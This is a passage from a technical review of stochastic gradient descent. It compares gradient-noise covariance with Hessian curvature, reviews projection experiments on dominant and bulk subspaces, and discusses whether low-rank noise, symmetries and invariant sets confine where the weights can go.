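5. Average over pairs, treating the alterations as independent between examples and equally large, with variance σ_w², in every direction that matters.

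The result is

Σ ≈ (σ_w²/2) × (1/N) ∑ᵢ hᵢ².

The ordinary Hessian H is the average of the single-example curvatures hᵢ, while the noise is a second moment of them. Two directions can therefore have the same average curvature but very different noise. Suppose every example has a curvature of 1 along one direction, while along another, one example in a hundred has a curvature of 100 and the others have none. The average curvature is 1 along both directions, but the average square is 1 along the first and 100 along the second.

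The derivation requires the paired inputs to be similar and the single-example gradients to be small relative to the curvature and the size of the weights. These conditions are weaker than those of the usual expansion around a minimum, which requires every single-example gradient to vanish there. But pairing examples within a class leaves out the noise from differences between classes, and that noise produces the outliers in many classifiers. It is present in ordinary random batches but not in balanced ones.

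For cross-entropy loss, the two-class example gives a similar conclusion without the duality. An example whose correct label has probability p close to 1 has curvature of about 1 − p and a squared residual of (1 − p)². Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the example's contribution to the curvature ninefold and to the noise a hundredfold.

### The measured power law

To compare magnitudes, Zhang and colleagues took the eigenvectors of H for one layer and measured the curvature H_ii and the noise variance Σ_ii along each. The measurements closely followed a power law,

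Σ_ii ∝ H_ii^γ.

If the noise were proportional to the curvature, γ would be 1. With γ = 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has about 630 times the noise.

They trained small networks with plain SGD on three, six or ten classes, four times each, without biases or batch normalisation. In the fully connected networks, they analysed the 50 by 50 matrix between the last two hidden layers. In the convolutional networks, they analysed the 128 by 20 matrix after the convolutional layers. The average exponents were:

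| Network and data | Cross-entropy: 3, 6, 10 classes | Squared loss: 3, 6, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.22, 1.19, 1.14 | 1.07, 1.01, 0.96 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.38, 1.33, 1.31 | 0.99, 1.03, 0.98 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.27, 1.43, 1.51 | 1.12, 1.03, 1.00 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.10, 1.08, 1.08 | 1.04, 1.00, 1.01 |

The noise always grew faster than the curvature with cross-entropy, and was close to proportional to it with squared loss. The second-moment formula gave similar exponents in nearly every case.

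Zhang and colleagues also prove that γ must lie between 1 and 2 if no single-example Hessian has negative eigenvalues. In that case, the average squared curvature is at least the square of the average curvature, and at most the average curvature times the largest single-example eigenvalue. A power law can stay between these limits for arbitrarily small curvatures only if its exponent is between 1 and 2. An exponent fitted over a limited range of curvatures can fall outside these bounds, and three of the twelve exponents for squared loss are slightly below 1.

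The contrast between the losses seems to depend on which examples have high curvature. In these layers, one large eigenvalue dominates each single-example Hessian. If the size of that eigenvalue is unrelated to the direction of its eigenvector, squaring it multiplies the noise by the same factor in every direction, and γ is 1. If the examples with the largest eigenvalues also have the eigenvectors closest to the sharpest directions of H, those directions get extra noise and γ exceeds 1.

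To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the dominant eigenvalues of the high-curvature examples with their average and almost removed the other examples. The remaining eigenvalues are then all equal, which makes an exponent of 1 nearly inevitable. The informative result is that the noise and curvature hardly changed for squared loss but changed substantially for cross-entropy. This difference between the losses is unexplained. The squared-loss networks applied a softmax before computing the loss, so their exponents may not carry over to networks with unrestricted outputs, such as those of Mori and colleagues.

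The power law describes single layers, not whole networks. In the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the matrix analysed contains 2,500 of about 3.1 million weights. In a deeper MNIST network with four hidden layers, the exponent fell from 1.39 in the first layer analysed to 1.11 in the fourth. When Zhang and colleagues analysed the layers together, the points no longer fell on one line, although the second-moment formula still described the noise well. The exponent also varied with batch size and learning rate, and changed during training.

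### How well the directions match

If Σ and H had the same eigenvectors, Σ would be diagonal in the eigenbasis of H. Zhang and colleagues measured how far Σ is from diagonal by dividing each off-diagonal entry Σ_ij by the square root of Σ_iiΣ_jj, which turns the covariance into a correlation. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the average absolute correlation over the top 100 directions was 0.066. Randomly rotating the noise would give about 0.2, according to an estimate that treats the noise as having about 20 equally strong directions. The eigenvectors therefore match much better than chance, though not exactly.

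The largest off-diagonal entries, which can't be seen from the average, connect the few sharpest directions with the others. Another standard measure, the size of ΣH − HΣ, gives extra weight to pairs of directions with very different curvatures. By that measure, the mismatch could exceed that of a random rotation. Zhang and colleagues consider the measure misleading for such spectra, but it shows that the sharpest directions are not exact eigenvectors of the noise. This is compatible with the near-perfect overlap that Liao and Kyrillidis found between the top nine directions of Σ and H in two small classifiers, because two sets of eigenvectors can differ individually and still span the same subspace.

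### Limits that need no approximation

The factorisation gᵢ = Jᵢᵀrᵢ also gives an upper limit on the noise that holds at any point in training. For squared loss and any unit vector v,

vᵀΣv ≤ (maxᵢ ‖rᵢ‖²) vᵀGv.

For cross-entropy, the factor in brackets becomes the largest value of (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of example i. The noise is zero in any direction where the Gauss-Newton curvature is zero. If a ten-class network classifies all its training examples correctly, every pᵢ is at least 0.1, so the noise in any direction is at most nine times the Gauss-Newton curvature.

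There is no matching lower limit, since a sharp direction can have little or no noise. The noise should therefore favour roughly the same directions as the curvature, but its strength also depends on the loss, which examples still have large residuals, and the layer. The results from these small networks give reasonable support to theories of escape from sharp minima that assume only these shared directions, but not to theories that assume Σ is a fixed multiple of H.

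## Does learning happen in the directions where the noise is largest?

After the first few dozen steps, learning happens mostly outside the noisiest directions. In many classifiers, these directions nearly coincide with the dominant subspace, the span of the top C Hessian eigenvectors, which also contains most of the gradient. Yet training stalls when updates are restricted to this subspace, and it continues almost unchanged when that part of each update is removed. The gradient is large in these steep directions because the weights keep oscillating along them, which has no lasting effect on the loss.

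### Why the dominant subspace looked like the place

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the dominant subspace. They used SGD to train a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the measurements, however, they computed the gradient and the Hessian over the whole training set. The share was small at first and soon came close to 1.

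They suggested that learning happens in this subspace because, to first order, a step of −ηg lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If nearly all of ‖g‖² comes from the dominant subspace, a step that uses only that part of the gradient should lower the loss by nearly as much. They added that projecting every update onto the subspace might change the dynamics over many steps, and left that experiment for later work.

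They also considered an argument for the opposite conclusion. One step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by about I − ηH, which shrinks its components in high-curvature directions fastest, so after many steps the gradient should lie in the bulk. They rejected this argument partly because of a toy model in which a softmax classifier is trained on clusters of zero width. The bulk directions in that model are flat, so the gradient has no component there and learning has to happen in the dominant subspace. In a real network, the bulk directions can still have a small slope.

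### Projecting every update

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the missing experiment. They trained three small networks with squared loss and batches of 50 examples:

| Network | Data | Dominant directions | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers of width 200 | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, three layers of width 32 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.001 |
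| Transformer, two layers of width 64 | 1,000 film-review sentences (SST2) | 2 | 0.001 |

Each run began with ordinary SGD until the dominant part of the gradient averaged more than 95 per cent of the gradient's length (about 90 per cent of its squared length). After that, some runs projected every update onto the dominant subspace, and others projected every update onto the bulk. The subspace was recomputed at each step, so an outdated estimate cannot explain the results.

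With dominant-only updates, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. With bulk-only updates, which discard most of each step, the loss fell as fast as under ordinary SGD. Both networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53 per cent for the convolutional network and about 69 per cent for the Transformer. Dominant-only training also stalled with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8. It also failed in the Local SGD runs in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*.

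Song and colleagues then traced the gradient's alignment to the noise. When they switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000, the dominant share of the gradient dropped almost at once to nearly zero. Switching from full-batch descent to SGD raised it to nearly 1. The argument that Gur-Ari and colleagues had rejected is therefore correct for full-batch training with small steps. The two methods also followed nearly the same path through weight space from the same starting point, even though their gradients pointed in almost perpendicular directions.

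When Song and colleagues added isotropic Gaussian noise to full-batch gradient descent, the gradient again moved into the dominant subspace, more so with stronger noise. The noise therefore needs no special shape to have this effect, and a gradient that lies in a few directions is not evidence that the noise has low rank.

### One steep direction and one shallow one

Song and colleagues reproduce all of this with two weights and the loss

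L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

The curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y. There are two training examples, with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and SGD picks one at random for each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the updates are

x_new = 0.9x ∓ 0.01y,

y_new = 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x,

where the sign depends on the example. From a start at (1, 1), x falls quickly towards zero but never settles, because every step kicks it by 0.01y. When y has reached 0.5, x fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.0115. The gradient is 1000x along the steep direction and y along the shallow one, so typical values are 11.5 and 0.5. About 99.8 per cent of its squared length lies along x.

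The steep direction, x, makes no net progress on average, although by the first-order argument it should also account for 99.8 per cent of the progress. To first order, each step lowers the loss by η × 11.5², or about 0.013, along x and by 0.000025 along the shallow direction, y. But because of the curvature, a step of length s along x also raises the loss by 500s², and most of that length is noise. This increase also averages 0.013, which cancels the decrease. Along y the increase is negligible, so the gains add up, and y falls from 0.5 to 0.18 over another 10,000 steps.

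Over those 10,000 steps, ordinary SGD lowers the average loss from 0.19 to about 0.026. Dominant-only updates leave y at 0.5 and the average loss at 0.19. Bulk-only updates shrink y as before but freeze x at its value at the switch, leaving an average loss of about 0.08. In the real networks, bulk-only training kept up with SGD, so the fluctuations in the steep directions presumably contributed little to the loss.

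Without noise, x shrinks by 10 per cent per step and y by 0.01 per cent. Within 100 steps, nearly all of the gradient lies along y, as in the full-batch runs.

Large steps can keep x oscillating even without noise. At a learning rate of 0.002, each full-batch step multiplies x by 1 − 0.002 × 1000 = −1, so x alternates between two opposite values while y shrinks by 0.2 per cent per step. Networks trained with large steps tend towards this state, known as the edge of stability. Their largest Hessian eigenvalue rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. When Song and colleagues trained the MNIST network with full batches and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient moved into the dominant subspace when the largest eigenvalue reached the threshold of 2/0.1 = 20. Again, dominant-only updates stalled and bulk-only updates kept pace with ordinary descent.

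Training with momentum also tests this explanation. Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, so steps that keep their direction build up and steps that alternate cancel. Song and colleagues measured how far the MNIST network moved along each part of the gradient, relative to the length of that part. With a nominal learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, this effective learning rate was about 0.1 in the bulk, ten times the nominal value, and 0.0012 in the dominant subspace.

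### How large a step each subspace tolerates

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, derive exact conditions for quadratic losses. Take a single direction with curvature λ, where the gradient has size a and the noise of a batch has variance τ². A step along that direction lowers the loss on average only if

η < (2/λ) × a²/(a² + τ²).

The first factor is the usual limit without noise, and the second lowers it when noise dominates the gradient. In the example with y at 0.5 and x at a typical 0.0115, τ² is 2,500 along x, so the limit there is 0.002 × 132/2,632 = 0.0001. This equals the learning rate, which is why x has stopped improving. Along y, the limit is about 0.3. At any learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.3, a dominant-only step raises the average loss and a bulk-only step lowers it.

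For subspaces with many directions, Deng and colleagues prove that the dominant limit is the lower one as long as the gradient's dominant share stays below a threshold, which approaches 1 as the gap in curvature grows. They concede that the order can reverse close to convergence, so this explanation applies only while the loss is well above its minimum.

They also calculate the level at which the alignment settles. For small steps, each direction's long-run contribution to the gradient's squared length is proportional to λτ². Suppose ten directions have a curvature of 100 and 10,000 directions have a curvature of 0.01. With isotropic noise, the ten high-curvature directions contribute 1,000/(1,000 + 100), or 91 per cent, of the squared length. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, they contribute more than 99.99 per cent. Anisotropic noise therefore strengthens the alignment, but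 curvature alone produces most of it.

In simulations with 500 dimensions, the dominant share fell at first, then rose to a stable level that was closer to 1 when the curvature gap was larger. The theory assumes a fixed Hessian and noise that does not change with the weights. It also assumes that the dominant directions make up a fixed fraction of all directions. That fraction was one in ten in the simulations, but a real classifier may have ten dominant directions among millions.

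### Changing the two parts separately

If steep directions limit the step size and progress comes from shallow ones, then enlarging only the bulk part of each update should speed up training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BSFA* on a two-layer Transformer with two million weights. After 4,000 steps of SGD, they multiplied either the dominant or the bulk part of the update by factors between 0.1 and 3 and left the other unchanged. Rescaling the dominant part hardly changed the speed of training, but larger factors caused more frequent spikes in the loss. Tripling only the bulk part made training much faster, while tripling both parts made it diverge.

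Their optimiser halves the dominant part and multiplies the bulk part by up to four. With it, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 needed 50 epochs to reach the test accuracy that tuned SGD with momentum reached in 200. For an image Transformer and two small language models with 72 and 134 million weights, a version that used fewer resources needed about half as many steps as the standard optimiser AdamW, but each step took 9 to 18 per cent longer. Peak memory use for the smaller language model rose from 10.2 to 18.2 gigabytes per processor, though storing the extra data in four-bit numbers reduced it to 11.5.

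The version that needs less computation finds the dominant directions without the Hessian. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which recent updates vary most. This works because the weights oscillate most in the steep directions. A PCA of the weights over a long stretch of training finds different directions. In the two-weight example, y moves by only 0.0015 in 30 steps, much less than the typical fluctuation of x, but by 0.32 in 10,000 steps. This difference explains how earlier researchers, as Song and colleagues point out, could train a ResNet8 in a subspace of 15 dimensions. They built the subspace from a PCA of the weights along an earlier run, so it followed the slow movement and not the oscillation.

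The dominant part of the update is useful because it limits the curvature. Song and colleagues found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell under dominant-only updates and rose faster under bulk-only updates than under SGD. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (Zakarin and Singh, 2025) shows how losing this limit affects networks trained with bulk-only updates from the first step. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, a fully connected network trained without updates in the top ten directions reached a test accuracy of 38.6 to 39.0 per cent, compared with 39.7 per cent for SGD. At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD reached 40.8 per cent, while three runs without updates in the top twenty directions reached 20 to 33 per cent.

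Zakarin and Singh attribute such failures to curvature that keeps growing across the whole spectrum. Removing the top directions prevents overshoot only in those directions, so continued growth would eventually push other eigenvalues past 2/η too. When they switched to bulk-only updates later in training and raised the learning rate, the loss fell faster than under SGD at first, but then also became unstable.

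They also found that the dominant subspace does support learning for a short period. An MNIST network that switched to dominant-only updates at step 30 kept improving until about step 50, and bulk-only training was slower during this phase. The steep directions seem to matter for progress until the weights reach the valley floor, after which only movement along the floor lowers the loss much further.

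When Zakarin and Singh mixed the two parts in different proportions, a larger bulk part lowered training loss, but mixtures that favoured the dominant part gave the best test accuracy. Song and colleagues saw no such trade-off in a preliminary test on the full MNIST dataset, where bulk-only training matched SGD's test accuracy.

### A different subspace with the same name

One experiment seems to contradict these results, but it uses a different definition of "the bulk", based on what training does to small changes in the initial weights rather than on the Hessian. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found that a network could not learn when they restricted training to this bulk, and that training outside it worked about as well as usual.

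Their main network had one hidden layer of 64 neurons and 4,810 weights, and classified small images of handwritten digits. They computed the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every final weight with respect to every initial weight. Its singular values measure how much training stretches or shrinks a small initial displacement. Around 500 were greater than 1, about 750 were less than 1, and roughly 3,000 were almost exactly 1. They call the directions in this last group the bulk. A displacement along one of them passes through training nearly unchanged and has almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images, though it does affect predictions for random noise images.

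Adding a completely flat direction to the two-weight example shows how the definitions differ. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a displacement along a direction of curvature λ shrinks by a factor of e^(−λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. At t = 10, the three directions compare as follows:

| Direction | Curvature | Displacement left after training | Song and colleagues | Belrose and Scherlis |
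|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1,000 | 0 | Dominant | Outside the bulk |
| Shallow | 1 | 0.00005 | Bulk | Outside the bulk |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | Bulk | Bulk |

The lasting progress comes from the shallow direction, which Song and colleagues count as bulk but Belrose and Scherlis do not. The numbers for the digit network fit this picture. Its Hessian bulk would have 4,800 dimensions, all but the top ten. About 1,810 dimensions lie outside Belrose and Scherlis's bulk, and at most ten of these can be top Hessian directions, so training can use at least 1,800 dimensions of the Hessian bulk at any moment. Training can therefore succeed in the Hessian bulk and fail in Belrose and Scherlis's bulk without contradiction.

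### Is the noisy subspace "task-relevant"?

The number of directions in the dominant subspace can depend on the labels. When Gur-Ari and colleagues relabelled the MNIST digits as even or odd, the Hessian had two large eigenvalues instead of ten, although the images still formed ten clusters. This qualifies the earlier evidence that the number of outliers matches the number of clusters in the data. But when they shuffled the ten labels at random, ten large eigenvalues remained, so these directions appear even if the labels have no real connection to the images.

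After the first steps of training, "sensitive" describes the dominant subspace better than "task-relevant" does, if "task-relevant" means that moving the weights in a direction lowers the loss. A small displacement within this subspace raises the loss sharply, so the weights stay close to the valley floor, where further movement in these directions can reduce the loss only slightly.

Training uses far more directions than the network has outputs, and these directions depend less on the labels than Li and Huang's definition requires. Belrose and Scherlis could train their ten-class network in about 300 of the directions with singular values below 1, or in about 1,000 of those with the largest singular values. When they shuffled the labels, the bulk stayed much more similar to the original than chance would predict, and therefore so did the space outside it. When they replaced the images with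 random noise, the bulk almost disappeared.

If noise moved the weights only within the dominant subspace, it would push them in the directions where the loss pulls them back fastest. Only the gradient would move them in the directions of lasting progress, so the diffusion would not be a search among useful solutions. The projection experiments do not show whether noise in the bulk helps with such a search, because bulk-only updates keep both the gradient and the noise there. The small-step runs show only that the loss can fall without noise in the bulk, since full-batch descent had no noise and followed nearly the same path as SGD.

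## Does low-rank noise confine where the weights can go?

Low-rank noise usually does not confine the weights. The rank of Σ is the number of directions in which noise can move the weights in a single step, but over many steps the weights can spread into many more. The gradient turns earlier random displacements into new directions, and the noisy directions themselves change as the weights move. The training data and the network's symmetries do cause some lasting confinement, but the number of outputs does not determine how much.

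Fjellström and Nyström (2022) argue for confinement in *Deep Learning, Stochastic Gradient Descent and Diffusion Maps*. Most eigenvalues of H are close to zero, and if Σ is roughly proportional to H, there is almost no diffusion along the corresponding directions. One can then picture SGD as exploring far fewer than P dimensions. They present this as a heuristic and note that it lacks a quantitative theory. Li and Huang apply a stronger version of the same idea, restricted diffusion, to the kernel K.

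### One noisy direction can fill two dimensions

Suppose the loss is ½(x² + 2y²), so that H = diag(1, 2), and the noise always acts along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with unit variance per unit of time, so that its covariance Q has rank one. Gradient descent shrinks y twice as fast as x, so a random kick of (1, 1) shrinks to (0.37, 0.14) after one unit of time and (0.14, 0.02) after two. Kicks of different ages therefore point in different directions, and their sum can reach any point in the plane.

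In the long run, the spread that the noise adds balances the spread that the gradient removes. The covariance S of the weights then satisfies the Lyapunov equation

HS + SH = Q.

Because H is diagonal, each entry of S is the matching entry of Q divided by the sum of two curvatures. Every entry of Q is 0.5, so S has a variance of 0.5/2 = 0.25 for x, a covariance of 0.5/3 = 0.167 and a variance of 0.5/4 = 0.125 for y. This matrix has full rank. Other choices give different results:

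| Curvatures | Noise direction | Variance of x | Covariance | Variance of y | Dimensions filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1)/√2 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 5° away from (1, 0) | 0.496 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | (1, 1)/√2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the second row, the noise lies along an eigenvector of H, so the gradient shortens each kick without turning it. The same is true in the last row, where the two curvatures are equal and every direction is therefore an eigenvector. Even a full-rank distribution can spread very little in some directions. In the first row, only 2.5 per cent of the variance lies along the narrow axis.

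Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, use the general form of this rule to describe SGD near a minimum, treating the loss as quadratic and the noise as constant. The weights settle into a distribution that fills the whole space if and only if no eigenvector of H lies in the null space of the noise covariance (the directions without noise). They also prove that if the noise covers only one block of coordinates, the gradient does not mix this block with the rest, and the condition holds within the block, then the weights spread within the block and converge to a single point in the other coordinates.

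A single noisy direction can thus spread into as many dimensions as there are distinct curvatures among the eigenvectors of H it has a component along, but it cannot spread to the other eigenvectors, so the alignment of Σ and H matters. If the noise lay exactly in the span of the top C eigenvectors of H, the weights would never leave that span in the quadratic model. The measured alignment is close but not exact, and the bulk contains some noise of its own.

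### Weak noise in flat directions adds up

Small amounts of noise in the bulk matter because little curvature opposes them. For small steps, the long-run variance of the weights along an eigenvector with curvature λ is

(η/2B) × (noise variance along it)/λ.

If the noise is proportional to the curvature, λ cancels and the weights spread equally in every direction, however anisotropic the noise is.

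In the earlier example, ten directions have a curvature of 100, 10,000 have a curvature of 0.01, and the noise is proportional to the curvature. The ten steep directions account for 91 per cent of the noise variance, and the effective rank of the noise is about 12. But in the long run, the weights have the same variance in all 10,010 directions, so 99.9 per cent of their total variance is in the shallow ones. With a learning rate of 0.001, the effect of a perturbation fades after about ten steps in the steep directions and about 100,000 in the shallow ones, so the shallow directions take much longer to approach their long-run variance. Even so, if the weights start from a single point, the shallow directions together account for half of the weights' total variance after about 50 steps.

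A low effective rank of the noise therefore gives almost no information about the effective rank of the region the weights explore. These figures assume that each batch is drawn independently.

### When the noisy directions turn

In a real network, Σ changes with the weights, which gives the noise a second way to spread. An upright wheel on a floor illustrates this. At any moment the wheel can roll along its heading or turn on the spot, but it cannot slide sideways. Suppose it rolls forwards one metre, turns left by 0.1 radians (about 6°), rolls back one metre and turns right by 0.1 radians. It then faces its original direction but stands about ten centimetres to the right of where it started. Rolling and turning have together moved the wheel sideways, because turning changes the direction in which it rolls.

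The Lie bracket of two motions is the direction of the net displacement after briefly following the first, then the second, then reversing the first, then reversing the second. *A voltage-conductance kinetic system from neuroscience* (2023) uses these brackets to state Hörmander's condition, which requires the noisy directions, together with all brackets built from them and the deterministic motion, to span the whole space. When the condition holds, the position of the process has a probability density over the full space at any time after the start, as *Parameter Inference for Degenerate Diffusion Processes* (2023) explains. The process therefore cannot stay on a lower-dimensional surface.

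The quadratic example is a special case. The bracket of a constant noise direction v with the gradient is Hv, up to sign. For v = (1, 1), Hv is (1, 2), so v and Hv span the plane. Taking further brackets with the gradient gives H²v, H³v and so on, which leads to the eigenvector rule of Barbieri and colleagues.

Hörmander's condition guarantees only that the weights can spread in every direction, and the spread through brackets can be tiny. If the wheel rolls and turns a tenth as much, it shifts sideways a hundredth as far. The theorem also applies to the diffusion model of SGD, not exactly to SGD itself. With a finite training set, there are finitely many possible batches, so after any number of steps the weights can be at only finitely many points and their distribution has no density.

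Researchers have checked the condition only in simplified settings. *Muon meets Tamed Langevin* (2026) verifies it for a Langevin-type process in which noise acts directly only on the momentum and reaches the weights through it. The noise is Gaussian and does not come from random batches. For SGD, the result Barbieri and colleagues use covers constant noise and a quadratic loss. To their knowledge, nobody has proved that the weights converge to a long-run distribution when the noise misses some directions and the loss is not quadratic.

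The weights can leave a bounded region even if only one fixed direction has noise. The expected time to leave is finite if the noise variance along that direction stays above some positive level throughout the region. The upper bound on this time grows exponentially with B/η, so the bound can be astronomically large.

### Where the noise stops, and where it never acts

Wojtowytsch describes the surface of weights that fit the data exactly, where the gradient noise is zero everywhere. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this surface would have about 10.5 million dimensions if it exists and is regular. SGD stops where it meets the surface and does not wander along it, whatever the rank of the noise on the way there. Label noise that changes from step to step prevents SGD from stopping this way, as does cross-entropy loss.

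Other directions have no noise because no example ever has a gradient along them. In the MNIST images, for example, pixels in the corners are always black, so the first-layer weights attached to them never receive a gradient. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case. If the training inputs do not span the whole input space, the component of the first-layer weights in the unused directions keeps its initial value. Likewise, adding the same vector to the readout weights of every class does not change a softmax classifier's predictions, so the sum of these weight vectors over the classes stays fixed. With 512 features, this removes 512 of the readout's 5,120 dimensions, which leaves the earlier rank limit of 4,608. In both cases, the noise can never move the weights along these directions because the directions do not depend on the weights, though weight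 decay can still shrink the weights along them.

Rescaling symmetries behave differently, because their directions turn. Take a network with two weights and the output w₂w₁x. Every example's gradient is a multiple of (w₂, w₁), so the noise has rank one. No example has a gradient along (w₁, −w₂), the direction that enlarges one weight and shrinks the other without changing their product. If the weights moved smoothly, they would stay on a curve where

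c = w₁² − w₂²

is constant. They would do so although the noisy direction turns, so turning alone does not guarantee that noise spreads into new dimensions.

However, SGD takes finite steps, and a step of s(w₂, w₁) multiplies c by 1 − s², so c shrinks whether s is positive or negative. If s is about ±0.01, c falls by 0.01 per cent per step and by 63 per cent over 10,000 steps. If the weights start at (2, 0.5) and fitting the data keeps their product near 1, they drift towards (1, 1). The noise variance in the direction of this drift is zero at every point along the way.

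Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse a wide class of such symmetries. Let C(θ) be a quantity that smooth gradient descent leaves unchanged, like c in the example. In the diffusion model without weight decay, its average rate of change under SGD is

(η/2B) tr(Σ∇²C),

where ∇²C is the matrix of second derivatives of C. For the two-weight network, this is positive when the first weight has more noise than the second and negative when it has less. The drift therefore stops when the noise in the two weights is equal. Ziyin and colleagues call such a point a noise equilibrium. They prove that there is exactly one along each symmetry direction, apart from special cases such as a perfect fit, where the noise is zero. The equilibrium can also lie at infinity. The weights before a normalisation layer are an example,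 since rescaling them has no effect on the output and noise makes them grow without limit unless weight decay holds them back.

In their matrix-factorisation experiments, SGD ended at the solutions the theory predicts, while gradient descent from the same starting weights ended about an order of magnitude away. Ziyin and colleagues note that gradient descent with finite steps should in principle show the same drift, but they found it much easier to reach these equilibria with SGD. Noise can therefore determine where the weights end up along a direction that has no noise, by moving them steadily rather than scattering them.

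### Sets that trap the weights

Symmetries can also create regions that SGD cannot leave. Chen and colleagues call a region an invariant set if SGD that starts inside it stays inside, whatever the batches, batch size and learning rate. They study two kinds:

- A neuron whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If its activation function is zero at zero, as with ReLU and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), no example gives any of these weights a gradient.
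- Two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights. Every example gives both neurons the same gradient, so they stay identical.

A fully connected network has one set of the first kind for every hidden neuron and one of the second kind for every pair of neurons in the same layer. These sets come from the architecture and don't depend on the labels or the number of outputs.

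Noise can also attract the weights to such a set from outside. The noise that pushes the weights towards or away from the set shrinks in proportion to their distance from it, so each step multiplies the distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. On average, the distance grows by 5 per cent per step. But a step of 1.6 and a step of 0.5 together multiply it by 0.8, so after 100 steps the distance in a typical run is about 0.00001 of what it was at the start. The average still rises because the distance grows very large in a few runs.

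For a single weight θ and an invariant set at θ = 0, Chen and colleagues prove that the weight tends to stay near zero, once it is close enough, if

L″(0) + (η/4B) Σ″(0) > 0,

where the primes denote second derivatives with respect to θ. The first term is the curvature of the loss, and the second measures how fast the noise grows with distance. If the noise is strong enough, the condition holds even when the curvature is negative, so SGD can collapse onto a local maximum or a saddle point. For several dimensions, they prove a sufficient condition of the same type.

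In a two-layer linear network with label noise, this mechanism can stop a mode from being learned. Under their assumptions, this happens to a mode of strength s when s < ησ²/2B, where η is the learning rate, σ² is the noise variance and B is the batch size. The label-noise experiment of Corlouer and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005, a noise variance of 0.1 and a batch size of one, which gives a threshold of 0.00025. The weakest mode in that experiment had a strength of 0.4, so collapse requires much stronger noise or much weaker modes.

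Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, both with GELU in place of ReLU. They counted a neuron as vanished if the norm of its weights was less than 10 per cent of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by no more than about 10 per cent of their norms. After training, several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. The theory does not fully explain the results, because batch size had a more complicated effect than expected from a formula that depends only on η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

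This form of confinement depends on the strength of the noise as well as its shape. When the learning rate drops, a set that attracted the weights can start to repel them, and weights that are close to it but not exactly on it can leave. The closer they are, the longer this takes. The one-way jumps that Wang and Jacot proved for linear networks are more permanent, because L2 regularisation keeps pulling the weights towards lower rank.

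### How far the weights move in practice

Feng and Tu measured the wandering directly, in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020), and a journal article of 2021. They applied PCA to the path of the weights late in training, then compared the variance of the weights along each principal direction with the flatness of the loss there. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) gives the definition of flatness, which is the distance F between the two nearest points on either side of the minimum where the loss is e (about 2.7) times its minimum value. The variance followed an approximate power law,

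variance ∝ F⁻⁴.

A direction half as flat as another therefore had about 16 times the variance. This inverse variance–flatness relation held for different batch sizes and learning rates. Isotropic noise would produce the opposite, with more variance in flatter directions, because a particle under random collisions moves furthest where the least force opposes it.

The weights move mostly in a few steep directions, which at face value supports confinement. But the exponent is hard to explain by the shape of the noise alone. For a quadratic loss, F⁻⁴ is proportional to the square of the curvature, so under the formula for independent batches, the noise would have to grow as the cube of the curvature. Zhang and colleagues instead measured exponents between about 1 and 1.5 for single layers.

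Gross and colleagues derive an inverse relation in a two-layer linear network and trace it to the coupling between the layers. They find no such relation in a single-layer network. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, offer another explanation, based on how training programs draw batches. Most programs shuffle the examples and use each one once per epoch. If the weights barely change during an epoch, the batch gradients average to the full gradient, so the noise sums to zero over the epoch. With M batches per epoch, the noise in any two batches from the same epoch has a correlation of −1/(M − 1). With 1,000 batches this is only about −0.001, but together these small correlations are enough to cancel the noise over the epoch.

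If each step adds an independent kick of typical size 1 along a completely flat direction, the weight is typically about 316 from its start after 100 epochs of 1,000 steps. If the kicks instead sum to zero over each epoch, the weight returns to its start at the end of every epoch and is typically about 16 away halfway through.

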